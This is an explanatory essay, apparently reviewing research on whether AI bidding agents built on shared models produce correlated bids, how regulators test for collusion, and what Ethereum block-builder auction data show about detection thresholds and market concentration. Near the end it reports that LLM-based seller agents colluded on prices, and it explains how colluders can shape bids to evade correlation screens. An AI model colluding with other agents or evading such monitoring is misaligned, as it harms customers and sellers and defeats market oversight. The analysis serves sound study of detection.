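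Higher temperatures weakened the correlation, and the trend within developers was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002). Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a higher temperature. But the spread of the bids also rose, from 10.1 to 18.1. If those figures are standard deviations, the extra randomness would reduce a correlation of 0.070 to about 0.022 even if the shared part of the bids stayed the same. Customers also might not want agents that bid more erratically.

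A correlation of 0.053 would cost a seller very little. For two bidders whose bids follow a normal distribution with mean *μ*, standard deviation *σ* and correlation *ρ*, the average highest bid is

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\pi}}$$

If bids average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the seller receives 105.6 when the bids are independent, 105.5 when their correlation is 0.053 and 104.0 when it is 0.5. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that shared models can cause correlation than that the correlation does much damage.

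### Can different models think alike?

Most of the models in the experiment were small or old, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. More capable models may behave more alike, even if they come from different companies. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 64 trading scenarios and removed each model's response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining correlation between two models was higher when both were more capable. Whether they came from the same company made no significant difference.

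This doesn't necessarily contradict the near-zero correlation between different models in the auction. The scenarios also varied the price trend, volatility and analysts' views, but Ross and colleagues removed only the response to the price gap, so two models could look correlated just because both bought after a price rise. They also averaged five answers per scenario, which removes much of the randomness that would lower the correlation in actual trading. Finally, their seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them.

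Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that claims about models agreeing too much need a null model, as partner concentration does, and depend on which models and questions the analyst includes.

Other studies have found much stronger agreement outside auctions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they had different developers and architectures.

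Xu and colleagues cite Spiro (2026), *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, which reports a correlation of 0.77 to 0.78 between three models' forecasting errors. They suggest that forecasters agree because a question has a right answer, while bidding leaves more room for individual strategy. Forecasters can also make the same errors without having a common flaw. If two models both give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both are wrong by the same amount.

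*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) studies something closer to the coordination that matters in an auction. Each agent had to decide whether to take part in an activity that needed a certain share of the group. Repeated answers to the same prompt agreed 78% to 92% of the time in four of the settings, compared with about 50% for independent choices. In an exploratory test, the model Sol and Google's Gemini models agreed with each other 91% to 95% of the time, compared with 53% for independent choices. The agents appeared to base their decisions on identifiers in the prompt. Bidders that react the same way to a new order number could therefore make correlated bids without exchanging messages, even if they run on different models.

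### Comparing bidders in pairs

An operator with everyone's bids can look for this by checking whether two bidders' remainders are correlated, as economists have done for decades. In *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, Bajari and Ye (2003) argued that competing firms' bids should be independent once an analyst accounts for the cost information they can all see. Among road-maintenance firms in the American Midwest, two pairs of firms failed this test or a related one. The owners of all three firms involved had previously been penalized for bid rigging. But when Bajari and Ye added industry experts' views on normal profit margins, competition was by far the most likely explanation for the bids they studied.

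In the simulations by Xu and colleagues, the pair test could detect weaker coordination as it received more data. It had a 50% chance of detecting a correlation of about 3.1 divided by the square root of the number of rounds, which is 0.22 after 200 rounds and 0.022 after 20,000. If honest bidders were independent, the test would need about 3,400 rounds to have the same chance of detecting two agents with a correlation of 0.053.

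*Identification and Inference in First-Price Auctions with Collusion* (Schurter, 2023) shows that colluders who know about the test can choose losing bids that appear independent of the winning ones. A test for correlation then flags them no more often than it would flag honest bidders. Schurter proposes changing the competition from outside the ring, for example by raising the minimum price or admitting another bidder, and observing how each suspect responds.

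In one of Schurter's examples, two colluders and an outsider bid on an item, and then a fourth bidder joins. An analyst who assumes that everyone is competing would infer from a colluder's bids that the item is worth at most 0.83 to it before the fourth bidder joins and at most 0.93 afterwards. A new bidder can't change what the item is worth to the colluder, so the bidders can't all be competing. Schurter applied this method to timber auctions in British Columbia and concluded that four of the most active firms were not bidding competitively. He estimated that this reduced the seller's revenue by 6.6% in a typical auction.

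The method is designed to detect bidders who plan together. Agents that merely happen to share a model might respond to a new rival just as competitors would, and so pass the test.

An operator also needs to know which joint pattern to look for. *Missing Bids* (2023) compares each firm's bid with the lowest bid among its rivals and finds suspiciously few near ties in public procurement auctions. But agents that move together would tend to produce too many.

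### The Ethereum block auction

Xu and colleagues studied how correlated ordinary bidders are in a live market, the auction for the right to build blocks on Ethereum. About every 12 seconds, a randomly selected participant called the proposer can add the next block of transactions. Specialised firms called builders assemble possible blocks and offer the proposer a payment for choosing theirs. A relay passes on the highest offer and publishes the bids. The data cover 77,684 bids by 39 bidders in 5,408 auctions over 24 days.

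Honest builders have good reasons to bid alike. *How Exclusive are Ethereum Transactions?* (Pahari and Canidio, 2025) explains that builders with the same transaction should all raise their bids by the fee it pays. An analyst can subtract an increase that affects every bidder equally, but not one that affects only some of them. If a trader sends a valuable transaction to builders P and Q but not to R, the bids of P and Q rise together compared with R's, even if neither knows what the other is doing.

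Pahari and Canidio examined bids from an eight-minute period in December 2024. Of the 5,576 transactions that later entered the blockchain, 810 had been available privately to several builders. The 642 transactions available to only one builder accounted for 84% of the fees, so shared transactions probably explain only part of the correlation. Some traders also sent separate transactions with the same effect to different builders, but counting those as shared lowers the 84% share only to 77.2%.

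Another common cause is that one operator may run several builders, which is legal. Pairs that Xu and colleagues could trace to the same operator had a median correlation of 0.906. The five most striking pairs, each run by a single operator, had correlations of up to 0.992 and almost never outbid each other, so a collusion screen would have flagged lawful businesses first.

### A threshold that more data can't lower

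Flagging only 5% of honest pairs requires a threshold set at the correlation that 5% of them exceed. Among all pairs with enough shared auctions, that threshold was about 0.91. It fell to 0.81 after Xu and colleagues removed pairs known to share an operator, and to 0.50 after they also removed pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same times, which they assumed shared infrastructure.

More data makes each pair's correlation more precise, but doesn't make honest pairs less correlated. If 5 honest pairs out of 100 have true correlations above 0.81, a longer record will only confirm it. Xu and colleagues showed this with 55 pairs that had at least 3,000 auctions in common. They calculated the threshold from samples of different lengths and compared it with the threshold after shuffling the bids to remove any real connection:

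| Auctions per pair | Threshold in the real data | Threshold after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.910 | 0.153 |
| 300 | 0.902 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.898 | 0.050 |
| 3,000 | 0.893 | 0.028 |

The shuffled threshold shows what an operator could achieve if honest bidders were independent. Removing the five strongest patterns shared across the market lowered the real threshold only to 0.825 and raised the shuffled one, so it didn't solve the problem either.

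Colluders can stay below the threshold and still make money. Xu and colleagues estimate that a group of five with correlations of about 0.50 could take 4.6% of proposers' revenue, or nearly 5 ETH (Ethereum's currency) a day. A pair could take 0.5%. They calculated these figures from rearranged bids, and nobody has shown that any builders are colluding this way.

The range from 0.50 to 0.81 is also uncertain because there is no independent list of honest pairs. If some of the remaining pairs secretly share an operator or collude, even 0.50 may be too high. If some of the pairs that bid at the same times were real competitors, removing them made the lower figure too low.

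The right threshold also depends on how many false flags an investigator can handle. Xu and colleagues had 164 pairs with at least 1,000 shared auctions, so a 5% false-positive rate would produce at most about eight false flags. An authority that investigates each flag before acting, as the Swiss one did, could accept more false flags to catch weaker coordination.

### Would agents face the same problem?

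Block builders don't run language models, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they connect the two parts of their study by argument, not measurement. The laboratory agents were also far less correlated than the builders. If honest agents in a real market were nearly independent, the threshold could be close to the shuffled one, and the pair test would work well with enough data.

The average of +0.0001 between different models isn't enough to establish that. The threshold depends on the most correlated honest pairs, and the average can be near zero even if some pairs are at +0.3 and others at −0.3. The operator would need the full range of correlations between agents with different owners on the same kind of jobs.

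Agents in a real market may also share more than the laboratory agents did, such as news, price forecasts or suppliers. The laboratory agents shared six order features, and the analyst could see all six and subtract their effects. In an open market, the operator often can't see what each agent has read.

### Counting operators instead of accounts

Lawful shared operation and collusion can look identical in the bids, so Xu and colleagues propose measuring how many independent decision-makers a market has. An operator can then treat several accounts that bid alike as one bidder without knowing why they do so.

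The choice makes a large difference to the Herfindahl index, as it did when agent A's main partner split itself into twelve accounts. Xu and colleagues calculated the index for one day of builders' bids:

| How the bidders are counted | Number | Herfindahl index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each identity separately | 40 | 0.0655 | 15.3 |
| Grouped by known operator | 23 | 0.2277 | 4.4 |
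| Also grouped by similar bidding | 20 | 0.2782 | 3.6 |

The market looks like it has about 15 equal competitors when bidders are counted by identity, but only four or five when they are counted by operator. Neither figure shows whether anyone has colluded, because there is no calculation of how concentrated this market would be if all bidders were honest, as there was for the simulated markets.

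The index measures who held the highest bid, not whose blocks proposers accepted. Pahari and Canidio report that the largest builder, Titan, produces about half of all blocks. That share alone would add about 0.25 to an index based on accepted blocks.

The two sources of operator labels that Xu and colleagues used cover only 24 of the 48 builders seen that day, and one source can identify a builder only if that builder has won a block. The longer dataset rarely included the information needed to match a winning block to its builder, so using more days reduced coverage to 9 of 39 builders. The concentration figures therefore come from a single day.

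Similar bidding can help identify which unlabelled accounts share an operator. A similarity threshold of 0.80 found 95.8% of the pairs known to share an operator and flagged 5.4% of the others, some of which may also share one. But the 24 known pairs came from only six operators. Grouping accounts by bidding alone was unreliable. At one setting, it split one operator's five accounts and merged the accounts of two separate operators. It is better to combine information about who runs the accounts with information about how they behave, as with Sybil reviewers on the ERC-8004 registry.

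Even complete labels may not show how many decision-makers there are. BuilderNet is a joint project of two builders, Flashbots and Beaverbuild, and Beaverbuild also runs its own builder. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* that BuilderNet and Beaverbuild received their transactions from nearly the same sources. Counting them as two competitors would overstate the market's diversity, but merging them would ignore Flashbots' role in BuilderNet.

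For AI agents, the operator's name also doesn't show which model the agent uses. Forty companies with equal market shares have a Herfindahl index of 0.025. If 24 of them use one model and 16 use another, the index by model is 0.52. But treating all companies that use the same model as a single bidder would overstate concentration if their bids correlate at only 0.053.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) offers a measure in between, for agents that estimate the same quantity. If the errors of *m* agents have an average correlation of *ρ*, averaging their estimates is as informative as using

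$$\frac{m}{1+\rho(m-1)}$$

independent agents. At a correlation of 0.053, 24 agents count as about 11, and at 0.5 they count as about two. The formula isn't designed for auctions, but it shows how quickly the number of independent decisions can fall below the number of companies.

Counting decision-makers doesn't replace checking prices either. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), sellers ran on models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. As in the Cournot experiment, mixing models from different developers did not by itself reduce collusion.
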